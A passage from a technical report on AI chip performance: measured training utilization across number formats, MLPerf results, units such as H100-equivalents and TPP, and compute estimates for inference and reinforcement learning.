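- Fusing memory-bound steps with multiplications, and removing points where the GPU waited for the CPU, gained more than 8%.
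- Faster routing of tokens to experts gained 5%.
- Overlapping communication with computation gained 8%.
- Dividing the layers more evenly among groups of GPUs, so that fewer sat idle, gained 4%.

The fusions and the removal of CPU waits had a far larger effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model. They made it 93% faster, so nearly half of its time had been overhead that better software could remove.

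### Larger models and mixtures of experts

Large dense models gain more from narrow formats because the operations in a layer's matrix multiplications grow with the square of its width, while element-wise work grows only linearly. In Llama 3.1 405B, attention accounts for only about 4% of the operations and the output layer for about 0.5%.

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports BF16 and FP8 utilization for several models on H100s, measuring each against the peak rate for its format. SemiAnalysis did the analysis, but the measurements come from running NVIDIA's scripts on NVIDIA's cluster, so they are not fully independent. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, from the *Performance Summary Archive*, and gives $f$ for each comparison.

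| Model | GPUs | BF16 utilization | FP8 utilization | Speed-up | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 64 H100 | 54.5% | 38.1% | 1.40× | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 H100 | 53.7% | 35.5% | 1.32× | 0.49 |
| GPT-3 175B | 128 H100 | 54% | 39.5% | 1.46× | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 405B | up to 2,304 H100 | 54% | 43% | 1.59× | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | 31% | 20% | 1.28× | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300 | 38% | 22% | 1.13× | 0.23 |

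BF16 utilization is nearly the same for all three dense models, but FP8 utilization varies with model size. The two rows for Llama 3 70B suggest that communication also matters more in FP8. Going from 64 to 2,048 GPUs barely affected the BF16 run but reduced the FP8 run's throughput by 7%, probably because FP8 steps are shorter and leave less computation to overlap with communication.

Mixture-of-experts models reach a smaller share of the peak in every number format. Their experts sit on different GPUs, so each mixture-of-experts layer has to send every token to its experts and collect the results, in both the forward and the backward pass. NVIDIA says this makes throughput depend as much on communication as on computation. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* shows the effect of the network. DeepSeek-V3 reaches 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU on GB300 racks, which connect 72 GPUs directly, but 920 on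 B300 servers, which connect eight. The chips are nearly identical, with peaks about 10% apart. Real training may be slower than these figures, because NVIDIA's benchmarks force each expert to receive the same number of tokens.

NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* gives FP8 and NVFP4 throughputs for Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron 3 Super, and an earlier edition gives them for Llama 3 70B. Throughputs are in teraFLOP/s per GPU, and the Nemotron figures in the FP8 column are for MXFP8.

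| Model | GPUs | FP8 | NVFP4 | Gain | FP8 utilization | NVFP4 utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 64 GB200 | 1,861 | 2,201 | 1.18× | 37% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 GB300 | 2,355 | 3,321 | 1.41× | 47% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 256 GB200 | 2,129 | 2,944 | 1.38× | 43% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 256 GB300 | 2,646 | 3,575 | 1.35× | 53% | 24% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 64 GB200 | 571 | 587 | 1.03× | 11% | 6% |
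| Nemotron 3 Super | 64 GB300 | 817 | 839 | 1.03× | 16% | 6% |

The GB200 gains fit an $f$ of 0.47 for the 70B model and 0.71 for the 405B model. These values are close to those from H100s, even though the chip and the change of format are different, so Amdahl's law looks like a usable approximation for dense models.

The Nemotron 3 Super result is more worrying for projections that use the FP4 peak rate. NVIDIA did train the model in NVFP4, but in this benchmark NVFP4 made training only 3% faster than MXFP8, even though its peak rate is two or three times as high. In the earlier edition, NVFP4 was 11% slower than MXFP8 on B200s, though with the model divided among the GPUs differently.

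The GB300's extra FP4 capacity also benefits training unevenly. Its FP4 peak is 1.5 times the GB200's and its FP8 peak is the same, so NVFP4 runs should gain more from the newer chip than FP8 runs. On the 70B model, NVFP4 gained 1.51×, partly because of a simpler division of the model, while FP8 gained 1.27×. On the 405B model, NVFP4 gained 1.21× and FP8 gained 1.24×, so the higher FP4 peak made no visible difference.

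When the number format stays the same and all parts of the chip improve at about the same pace, training reaches about the same share of peak on the new chip as on the old one. In FP8, Llama 3.1 405B ran at 822 teraFLOP/s per GPU on 1,024 H100s (42% of peak) and 2,129 on 256 GB200s (43%). The GB200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 2.5 times its FP8 peak, so neither became much more of a bottleneck.

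NVIDIA includes attention in these throughputs, while the parameter rule leaves it out. NVIDIA's figures for DeepSeek-V3 work out to $2.6 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token, compared with $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ from multiplying the model's 37 billion active parameters by six. A utilization based on the parameter rule would therefore be about 15% lower than NVIDIA's for this model, and only 4% lower for Llama 3.1 405B.

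### Power and memory limits

Even a chip that only multiplied matrices would probably miss its rated peak. Running all the tensor cores at full clock speed can take more power than the chip is allowed to draw, which forces it to slow its clock. Patel and Nishball put the GB200's power at 1,200 watts. That allows 0.48 picojoules per operation at its BF16 peak and only 0.12 at its FP4 peak. This energy has to cover fetching data and keeping wide running totals as well as multiplying, and the energy for fetching and totals does not fall fourfold when the inputs shrink from 16 bits to 4.

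A comparison in the *Performance Summary Archive* gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. With identical settings on eight GPUs, Llama 3 8B ran in FP8 at 1,622 teraFLOP/s on the GB200 and 1,933 on the GB300, 19% more, although NVIDIA rates both chips at 5,000. NVIDIA attributes the GB300's advantage in MLPerf to more memory and a larger power budget. Extra memory should matter little to a small model run with the same settings on both chips, so power is the likelier cause. However, the GB300 also computes the exponentials in attention faster, which could explain some of the difference. The figures also cover whole training steps, so they isolate the effect less well than a test of multiplication alone would.

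Memory bandwidth is the other constraint. For the same Llama 3 8B feed-forward multiplication, reading the inputs and writing the result in BF16 takes at least 0.09 milliseconds on a GB200, compared with 0.77 milliseconds for the arithmetic at the BF16 peak. With FP4 inputs, the transfer takes 0.07 milliseconds and the arithmetic 0.19. The chip can do most of the transfer during the arithmetic, but it has much less time for this in FP4. In mixture-of-experts models, each expert processes only some of the tokens, so the GPU reuses each weight less often and the margin is even smaller.

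### What MLPerf adds

MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality. That time includes any extra training steps a number format needs to reach the target, which a throughput figure would not show.

The clearest comparison of formats is on Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 GB300 GPUs finished training in 64.6 minutes with NVFP4, 1.9 times as fast as 512 GB200 GPUs with FP8 in the previous round. The GB300's NVFP4 peak is 3 times the GB200's FP8 peak. Some of the speedup comes from better software and the GB300's other advantages, so the format's contribution is smaller than 1.9 times. NVIDIA also reports that, in the same round as the GB300 result, the GB300 was more than 4 times as fast as Hopper on this model with equal numbers of GPUs,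 whereas its FP4 peak is 7.6 times the H100's FP8 peak.

Larger MLPerf entries lose some efficiency. Wccftech lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.09 minutes on 4,096 GB300s and 2.02 minutes on 8,192, so doubling the chips made training 1.53 times as fast. A long training run may not lose as much, because MLPerf entrants split a fixed job among more GPUs, while a developer with more GPUs usually trains a larger model or uses larger batches. Patel and Nishball found almost no loss on Llama 3 405B between 576 and 2,304 H100s when the batch grew with the cluster.

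Rubin first appeared in the November 2026 round. NVIDIA (2026) trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs, compared with 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300s, a speed-up of 1.94×. On the six other benchmarks, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast per GPU as the GB300, including 1.6 times for Llama 3.1 8B. Rubin's dense peak is 3.5 times the GB300's in FP8 and 2.3 times in FP4, so training sped up by less than the peak rate increased, whichever of the two formats the runs used.

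CoreWeave reports that Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast as the older GB200 with 256 GPUs. With 72 GPUs, it trained Llama 3.1 8B 1.9 times as fast, cutting the time from 13.70 to 7.16 minutes. Both speed-ups are smaller than the peak rates imply, since Rubin's peak is 3.5 times the GB200's in both FP8 and FP4. CoreWeave calculated the speed-ups itself, and MLCommons has not verified them.

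DeepSeek-V3 may have gained the most because it spends so much time communicating, and Rubin doubles the bandwidth between GPUs in a rack, from 1.8 to 3.6 terabytes per second. Other parts of the chip improved by different amounts. Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra, and that each processor block computes exponentials twice as fast per clock cycle but does ordinary FP32 arithmetic no faster.

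If the GB300s in that DeepSeek-V3 comparison ran at 1,648 teraFLOP/s, as in NVIDIA's benchmark, the Rubin GPUs reached about 3,200 teraFLOP/s. That would be 18% of Rubin's dense FP8 peak, compared with 33% for the GB300. The estimate mixes two benchmarks and could easily be off by a fifth. It also reflects performance on very early software.

### Which utilization to assume

Software can raise utilization a lot after a chip ships. Patel and Nishball measured GPT-3 175B on the same 128 H100s throughout 2024. BF16 utilization rose from 34% to 54%, and FP8 utilization from 29.5% to 39.5%. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software alone made NVIDIA's existing hardware 20–85% faster, depending on the model.

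Vendors sometimes present such gains as hardware progress. NVIDIA describes the GB300's 1,648 teraFLOP/s on DeepSeek-V3 as about three times the GB200's throughput, but the comparison uses an older GB200 result of 606. The edition of the *Performance Summary* that lists the 1,648 figure also lists 1,292 for the GB200. The newer hardware therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.3, and newer software for the remaining factor of 2.1.

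Benchmarks are also short and tuned, so long production runs tend to have lower utilization. Meta reached 41% utilization in BF16 when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, and 38% in the stage with longer texts, compared with 54% in the later benchmark. Some of that gap comes from older software rather than the difficulty of a real run, so reducing benchmark utilizations by a quarter is probably slightly too large a cut.

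The values below are judgements based on these measurements. They apply to large training runs on Hopper and Blackwell chips, and each is a share of the dense peak for the format named.

| Main format | Central value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 40% | 30–50% |
| FP8 | 30% | 20–40% |
| FP4 (Blackwell only) | 15% | 6–25% |

The bottom of each range suits mixture-of-experts models and new hardware, and the top suits large dense models with mature software. FP4 has the widest range in relative terms because the only mixture-of-experts model with a published comparison gained little from it. On the GB200, the central values are 1.0 petaFLOP/s in BF16 and 1.5 in both FP8 and FP4. Until someone measures a larger gain on a large mixture-of-experts model, a forecaster should expect a switch from FP8 to FP4 to raise throughput by much less than the doubling in peak rate, and possibly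 not at all.

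## Units that put different chips on one scale

AI companies buy chips from several vendors and generations, so a forecaster needs one unit to add up H100s, Blackwells, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainiums. The usual units depend on number formats. The choice of unit makes practically no difference for NVIDIA's chips up to the GB200, but one Rubin GPU can count as either four H100s or nearly nine, depending on the unit.

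### The units and who uses them

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) use plain 16-bit FLOP/s in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and added up the advertised non-sparse rate of every chip in each system. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, whose 200,000 H100s and H200s, at 0.989 petaFLOP/s each, total $2.0 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP/s. The performance of leading systems grew 2.5× a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6× a year.

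Pilz and colleagues compared systems by their 16-bit performance, although developers changed training formats during the years they studied. Counting each system at its fastest format would have made some look more powerful than they were in practice, because few developers trained in 8-bit formats in the early 2020s. Extrapolating such a series would also have assumed that developers would keep switching to narrower formats. They acknowledge that a 16-bit series misses the real gains from lower precision. They used the fastest of the 32-, 16- and 8-bit rates only to decide whether a system was large enough to include.

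Epoch AI uses 8-bit H100-equivalents (H100e) in its chip sales data:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{chips} \times \frac{\text{dense 8-bit rate of the chip}}{\text{dense 8-bit rate of an H100}}$$

Its reasons are that a number of H100s is easier to picture than a number of operations per second, and that the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It uses 8-bit rates on the assumption that they reflect current practice at major labs.

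The remaining unit, total processing performance (TPP), comes from US export rules. It is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit operations or four 4-bit ones. The H100's TPP is $989 \times 16 = 15{,}824$ from its BF16 rate and $1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$ from its FP8 rate. Epoch AI uses TPP in a study of performance per dollar for chips sold since 2023.

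### Where the units disagree

Epoch AI says the choice between these units does not matter in most cases, because a chip's peak rate usually scales inversely with the width of the format. A chip that scales this way has the same TPP in every format, so the claim is easy to check. The table uses the dense rates given earlier, and its last three columns express each chip as a multiple of an H100.

| GPU | TPP from BF16 | TPP from 8-bit | TPP from FP4 | H100e, BF16 | H100e, 8-bit | H100e, highest TPP |
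|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | – | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The claim holds for the A100, H100 and GB200 but not for the GB300's FP4 rate or Rubin's BF16 rate, so no single correction factor can convert one unit into another. These exceptions matter because the GB300 alone accounted for 53% of the spending in Epoch AI's price-performance table in the last quarter of 2025.

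### The format behind Epoch AI's price-performance figures

The GB300's TPP depends on whether one uses its FP4 rate, and the prices show that Epoch AI did. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on GB300s bought 2.33 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s at their 2025 price of $26,000. The price of a GB300 in Epoch AI's chip sales data is $43,000. Relative to an H100, the performance of one GB300 must then be

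$$2.33 \times \frac{43{,}000}{26{,}000} \approx 3.85$$

The dense FP4 rate would give 3.79, the FP8 rate 2.53 and the sparse FP4 rate 5.05. For the GB200, the same calculation gives 2.50, close to the expected 2.53. The comparison with the 2016 P100 also fits the FP4 rate better. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the P100's performance. With Dally's 16-bit rate for the P100, the ratio is 177 if the GB300 is counted at its FP4 rate and 118 at its FP8 rate.

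Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Scoring the GB300 by its FP8 rate, with everything else in the table unchanged, lowers the growth to about 40% a year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 years to about 2. Purchases in 2025 then offer 68% more performance per dollar than those in 2024, instead of 91%. The 40% figure is better for forecasting training compute, because hardly anyone was training large models in FP4 in 2025.

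Epoch AI counts a GB300 as 2.5 H100s in its sales data, which uses 8-bit performance, and as 3.8 in its price study, which uses TPP. At $43,000 each, $10 billion buys about 233,000 GB300s, which are 588,000 H100e by the first count and 881,000 by the second. A forecaster who uses the price study to project a company's compute from its budget, then compares the result with the total in the sales data, would overstate the company's share by half.

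### Chips without FP8 and chips from other vendors

The A100 has no FP8 mode, so Epoch AI substitutes its INT8 rate of 624 trillion operations per second, which is 0.315 of the H100's FP8 rate. The two chips' BF16 rates have the same ratio, so the A100 gets the same score as it would in a BF16 comparison.

The H100e figure can still mislead readers about how much training the chips can do. Developers normally train large language models in floating-point formats, so they would use BF16 on A100s, at 0.312 petaFLOP/s, but could use FP8 on H100s, at 1.979. At those peak rates, matching one H100 would take more than six A100s, not the three that the H100e figure implies. The effect on totals is small because few A100s are involved. Epoch AI's sales data include about 900,000 A100s since the start of 2022, equivalent to 280,000 H100e. H100s and H200s added more than twice that many H100e in the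 second quarter of 2024 alone.

Rubin's INT8 rate is far below its FP8 rate, so using INT8 in place of FP8 would make one Rubin GPU worth only 0.13 of an H100. "8-bit" should therefore mean FP8 wherever a chip supports it, with INT8 only as a fallback.

Google's TPU v4 shows that an 8-bit count can also be too low. Epoch AI's sales data scores it at 0.14 H100e, but its 16-bit score is probably twice that, judging by a discrepancy with Epoch AI's price study. The study's "Other" group for the first quarter of 2023 consists of three TPU models and two NVIDIA chips made for China. Epoch AI reports that a dollar spent on this group bought 1.28 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the H100 at its 2025 price. The chips' 8-bit scores give only 0.91, but doubling the scores of the TPU v4 and the closely related v4i raises this to 1.28. The doubling would be expected if these two chips run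 BF16 as fast as INT8 and Epoch AI uses the format that gives each chip its highest TPP.

The TPU v7 is a more typical case. Epoch AI estimates that 51,254 were sold in the third quarter of 2025, with a combined capacity of 119,499 H100e. That makes each one worth 2.33 H100e:

$$2.33 \times 1.979 \approx 4.6 \text{ petaFLOP/s in 8-bit}, \qquad 4{,}600 \times 8 \approx 37{,}000 \text{ TPP}$$

How the TPU v7 compares with NVIDIA's chips depends on the unit. It is 8% behind the GB300 on the 8-bit count, but 39% behind by TPP, because TPP counts the GB300's extra FP4 throughput. Rubin is 3.8 times as fast as the TPU v7 in 8-bit, but would be only about 1.7 times as fast in BF16, assuming the TPU's BF16 rate is half its 8-bit rate. A forecast of Google's share of training compute should use the 8-bit comparison, unless there is evidence that Google's competitors train mostly in FP4.

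Despite these problems, counting chips without converting them would be worse. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The combined compute of each quarter's shipments doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the mix shifted towards more powerful chips.

### The unit in the AI 2027 forecast

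The best-known forecast to use H100-equivalents is the compute supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, defines an H100e by TPP, at about 15,800 per H100. But when he converts H100e into training budgets, he uses 16-bit operations. His table gives a leading AI company an average of 250,000 H100e in 2024 and a budget of $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ "fp16 FLOP" at 30% utilization. With his rounded rate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the H100, the calculation is

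$$250{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \times 0.3 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{27}$$

The FP8 rate would have given twice as much. Dean makes that conversion once, when he describes a future training run as $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, or $4 \times 10^{28}$ "at fp8 precision". Anyone reusing his totals should also check the utilization, because he assumes 40% instead of 30% in the caption to his chart of compute growth.

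Mixing TPP with 16-bit budgets was harmless for the chips on sale in early 2025, since the H100 and GB200 each have the same TPP whichever format is used, but it causes errors for Rubin. Dean expected Rubin to reach 6 petaFLOP/s in FP16, about 2.4 times the B200, mainly because of a larger die and a better manufacturing process. NVIDIA rates it at 4 petaFLOP/s in BF16, so the projection was 50% too high. But 6 petaFLOP/s in FP16 corresponds to a TPP of 96,000, and Rubin's highest TPP is 140,000, so the projection was 31% too low in TPP, the unit Dean used to define his H100e. He couldn't have known that NVIDIA would speed up FP8 and FP4 so much more than BF16.

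The forecast is still useful as a record of what one well-informed forecaster expected in 2025, including a tenfold increase in the world's AI compute between March 2025 and December 2027. Updating it with Rubin's actual specifications would require picking one number format first. By TPP, a million Rubin GPUs count as 8.8 million H100e. Multiplying by Dean's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s per H100e would give $8.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s in FP16, but the chips can do only $4 \times 10^{21}$.

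### How the unit changes a growth rate

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found 3.3× a year since 2022. Both figures use 8-bit rates from the chip sales data, so the difference comes from the period covered, not the unit. Pilz and colleagues also found 2.5× a year, but the match is a coincidence because their figure is for the largest individual supercomputers and uses 16-bit rates.

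So far, a 16-bit count of chip sales would probably show about the same growth as an 8-bit count. The two units give the same result for most of the chips that dominated sales in 2024 and 2025, and according to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had not recognised any revenue from Rubin by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Once Rubin ships in volume, 16-bit capacity will grow more slowly than 8-bit capacity.

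Suppose NVIDIA ships a million GB300s a quarter, then switches some or all of those shipments to Rubins without changing the total number of chips. The table shows the capacity added per quarter, in millions of H100e, and the growth compared with the first row.

| Rubin's share of shipments | 16-bit | 8-bit | Highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Half | 3.3 (1.3×) | 5.7 (2.25×) | 6.3 (1.7×) |
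| All | 4.0 (1.6×) | 8.8 (3.5×) | 8.8 (2.3×) |

Growth by TPP is lower than in 8-bit because TPP already counted the GB300 at its FP4 rate. Growth from the GB300 to Rubin is 2.2 times as large in the 8-bit column as in the 16-bit column. If the whole market went from GB300s to Rubins over two years, the gap would be a factor of about 1.5 a year, so growth of 2.5× a year in 8-bit would be only 1.7× in 16-bit. This is an extreme case, since Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's chips make up just over 60% of total compute, and other vendors may not limit BF16 performance as NVIDIA has.

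The 8-bit count seems the natural choice if most large runs use FP8, but Rubin's early MLPerf speed-ups over the GB300 are closer to the 1.6× in the 16-bit column than to the 3.5× in the 8-bit column. A forecaster who keeps using 8-bit H100e would therefore need to assume lower utilization for Rubin than for Blackwell, at least until its software improves. Otherwise, the forecast would overstate how much training capacity the switch to Rubin adds.

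The unit also affects comparisons between sites. The 100-megawatt site in NVIDIA's example, with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, has 162,000 H100e in BF16 or 354,000 in FP8. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the gap between those two numbers equals about eight months of growth. An H100e figure for any site with Rubin GPUs is hard to interpret unless the number format is stated.

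For fleets that predate Rubin, the choice of number format matters less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is a peak of about $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s in BF16 and twice as much in FP8. The uncertainty about how many chips OpenAI was using is much larger than any effect of the choice of unit.

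### Why export rules use the highest rate

US export rules define TPP in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which covers advanced chips. Under the October 2023 definition, TPP is twice the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the inputs. The doubling matches the way vendors count operations. Exporters must use the rate for dense matrices and, if formats give different results, the highest result. The GB300 therefore scores 60,000 and Rubin 140,000. With the sparse rate, Rubin would score 200,000.

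Someone forecasting training compute has good reason to count the format developers will use rather than take the highest value. But a regulator has to consider what a buyer could do with the chip, including things few developers do today. Using the highest value also makes the rule harder to get around. If the rule counted only 16-bit operations, a vendor could cut a chip's BF16 rate to get below a limit while leaving FP8 and FP4 untouched. Rubin shows that such a design is technically possible, although NVIDIA had commercial reasons for it. On BF16 alone, its TPP would be 64,000, less than half its official score.

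Multiplying by the bit length also prevents a chip from doubling its score by halving the width of its numbers without moving or processing more bits per second. The rule must use a number that anyone can work out from a specification sheet before the chip ships, so it cannot account for measured utilization.

TPP leaves out memory, so it is an incomplete measure of a chip's capability. Epoch AI scores the H20, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market, at 0.15 H100e. But Pilz and colleagues note that it matches the H100 on some inference workloads because it can move data to and from memory so quickly.

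## Counting compute for inference and reinforcement learning

FP4 rates are better suited to counting compute for inference than for pretraining. Inference doesn't require accurate gradients, and software companies already serve models with 4-bit weights. NVIDIA used a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit formats when it benchmarked coding agents on the GB300. How close a chip comes to its FP4 rate depends on which part of a request it is processing.

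### Prefill and decode

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together and stores intermediate results for each one, called keys and values, in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the model's weights and the cached results from memory again for every token.

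Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long prefill and decode take on a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The model's weights are in 4 bits and its attention runs in 8 bits. The rack handles 100 requests together, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. At the rack's peak rates, prefill takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of moving data. Decode takes at most 50 milliseconds of arithmetic but 918 milliseconds of moving data, mainly because the rack reads 500 gigabytes of weights a thousand times.

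### A roofline for one Rubin GPU

The roofline model, a standard tool in computing, estimates the fastest rate a chip can reach on a given task:

$$\text{rate} = \min(\text{peak rate},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte})$$

Rubin has a dense FP4 rate of 35 petaFLOP/s and 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so it needs

$$\frac{35 \times 10^{15}}{19.2 \times 10^{12}} \approx 1{,}820 \text{ operations per byte}$$

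before arithmetic becomes the limit. An NVFP4 weight takes up 4.5 bits, or 0.56 bytes. A single token uses each weight for two operations, which is 3.6 operations per byte. At that ratio the chip reaches 0.07 petaFLOP/s, or 0.2% of its peak. Processing more tokens together spreads the cost of each read, and it takes 513 of them to reach 35 petaFLOP/s.

The table gives the highest possible rate for a layer's weights, in petaFLOP/s, counting only the time to read those weights.

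| Tokens processed together | NVFP4 | FP8 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 256 | 17.5 | 9.8 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 35 | 17.5 | 4 |

With 64 tokens sharing each read, NVFP4 is 3.6 times as fast as BF16, which is the ratio of 16 bits to 4.5. Their peak rates differ by a factor of 8.75. The sparse rating of 50 petaFLOP/s makes no difference until more than 513 tokens share each read, and reaching that rate would take 732 tokens.

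A long prompt provides enough tokens for prefill to run near the peak. Decode processes only one token per request at each step, so the operator has to batch many requests together. A mixture-of-experts model needs even more requests because each token uses only some of the weights. In Kimi K2.6, each weight is used for about one token in 31 on average, so a rack would need roughly 16,000 simultaneous requests for decode to run near the peak.

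Even that would not be enough, because every request has its own KV cache. With 8,500 tokens of context, the rack must read about 270 megabytes of cached results per request for each new token. On a Rubin rack, this takes 0.2 microseconds, while the multiplications with the weights take 0.025 microseconds at the FP4 rate. Adding requests increases both times proportionally, so decode in this example can't exceed about an eighth of the FP4 peak.

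Operators can narrow the gap with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so one read of memory serves several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode throughput. Operators can also start processing the next prompts while decode leaves the arithmetic units idle. With 8,000-token prompts, this makes arithmetic the limit beyond about 870 requests per GB200 rack.

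Epoch AI then fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs from SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic rate but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Bandwidth is therefore more of a constraint than it would be if chips reached their specified peaks. If Rubin has the same efficiencies, the threshold of 513 tokens rises to about 1,100.

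With those corrections, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce. Counting two operations per active parameter for every prompt and answer token, then dividing by the chips' dense FP4 peak, gives the share of that peak used for multiplying by the weights.

| Prompt length, with a 1,000-token answer | Answer tokens per second | Share of FP4 peak |
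|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 27% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 24% |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10% |

The first two shares are well above the 15% that seems reasonable for FP4 training on Blackwell. They come from a model in which every chip is always busy, so actual services will achieve lower shares. Still, for short and medium prompts, the FP4 rate is at least as meaningful for inference as for training.

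### Generation in reinforcement learning

Some of what developers call training is also inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem, a checker or another model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next set. Hardwareluxx reports that the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training added a reinforcement learning test that trains the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 with GRPO, a method that compares each answer's score with the scores of the model's other answers to the same problem.

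Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If every answer is used in one update, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the developer discards half the answers before training, generation accounts for 40%.

Generation takes a larger share of the time because it is nearly all decode. The next table shows estimates of that share for a model like Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, with 4-bit weights for generation and an average context of 8,500 tokens. The estimates use Epoch AI's fitted bandwidth and delay and assume no speculative decoding. They also assume that updates run in FP8 at 20% utilization, as in NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, or about 375,000 tokens per second.

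| Answers written at once | Tokens written per second | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 30,000 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 106,000 | 78% |
| 4,000 | 283,000 | 57% |
| 16,000 | 486,000 | 43% |

No user is waiting for the answers, so developers can choose large batches. But answers vary in length, and as the short ones finish, fewer remain to share each read of the weights. A run that starts each round by generating 4,000 answers at once could therefore spend much of its time at the speeds in the table's upper rows.

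Developers can generate with 4-bit weights even if the updates run in FP8 or BF16, since generation involves only the forward pass. In this example, 4-bit weights make generation 31% faster than 8-bit weights when generating 1,000 answers at once and 9% faster when generating 16,000. The benefit shrinks because the KV cache, which stays in 8 bits, makes up a growing share of the memory traffic.

The drawback is that the rounded model assigns slightly different probabilities to each token than the model being trained, so training uses text generated by a somewhat different model. Developers can correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities. They can also train the model to work with 4-bit weights, as DeepSeek did in a later stage of training V4.

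For a forecast, the low arithmetic rate of decode matters more than the number format. With 1,000 answers generated at once, generation and updates together average about 6% of the rack's FP8 peak, compared with 20% for the updates alone. Applying a pretraining utilization to all of a developer's chip-hours would therefore overstate the reinforcement learning operations by a factor of three or more. Projecting generation in tokens and then converting to FLOP is safer.

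### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Since FLOP/s describes decode so poorly, Epoch AI published an alternative index in November 2026. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many agentic requests a chip can serve at once, where each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. An agentic request comes from a model that works through a long task with tools, such as writing software. The scores are in GB300 equivalents, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

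With so much context, a chip's memory size largely determines how many requests it can hold. For Kimi K2.6, each request's KV cache would take up about 8.3 gigabytes, and each group of chips would need another 500 gigabytes for a copy of the weights. An eight-GPU H100 server, with 80 gigabytes per GPU, would have room for about 2 requests per GPU. The H200 has the same arithmetic rate but 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would have room for 9. A GB300 rack would fit 34 per GPU, partly because its 72 GPUs share one copy of the weights.

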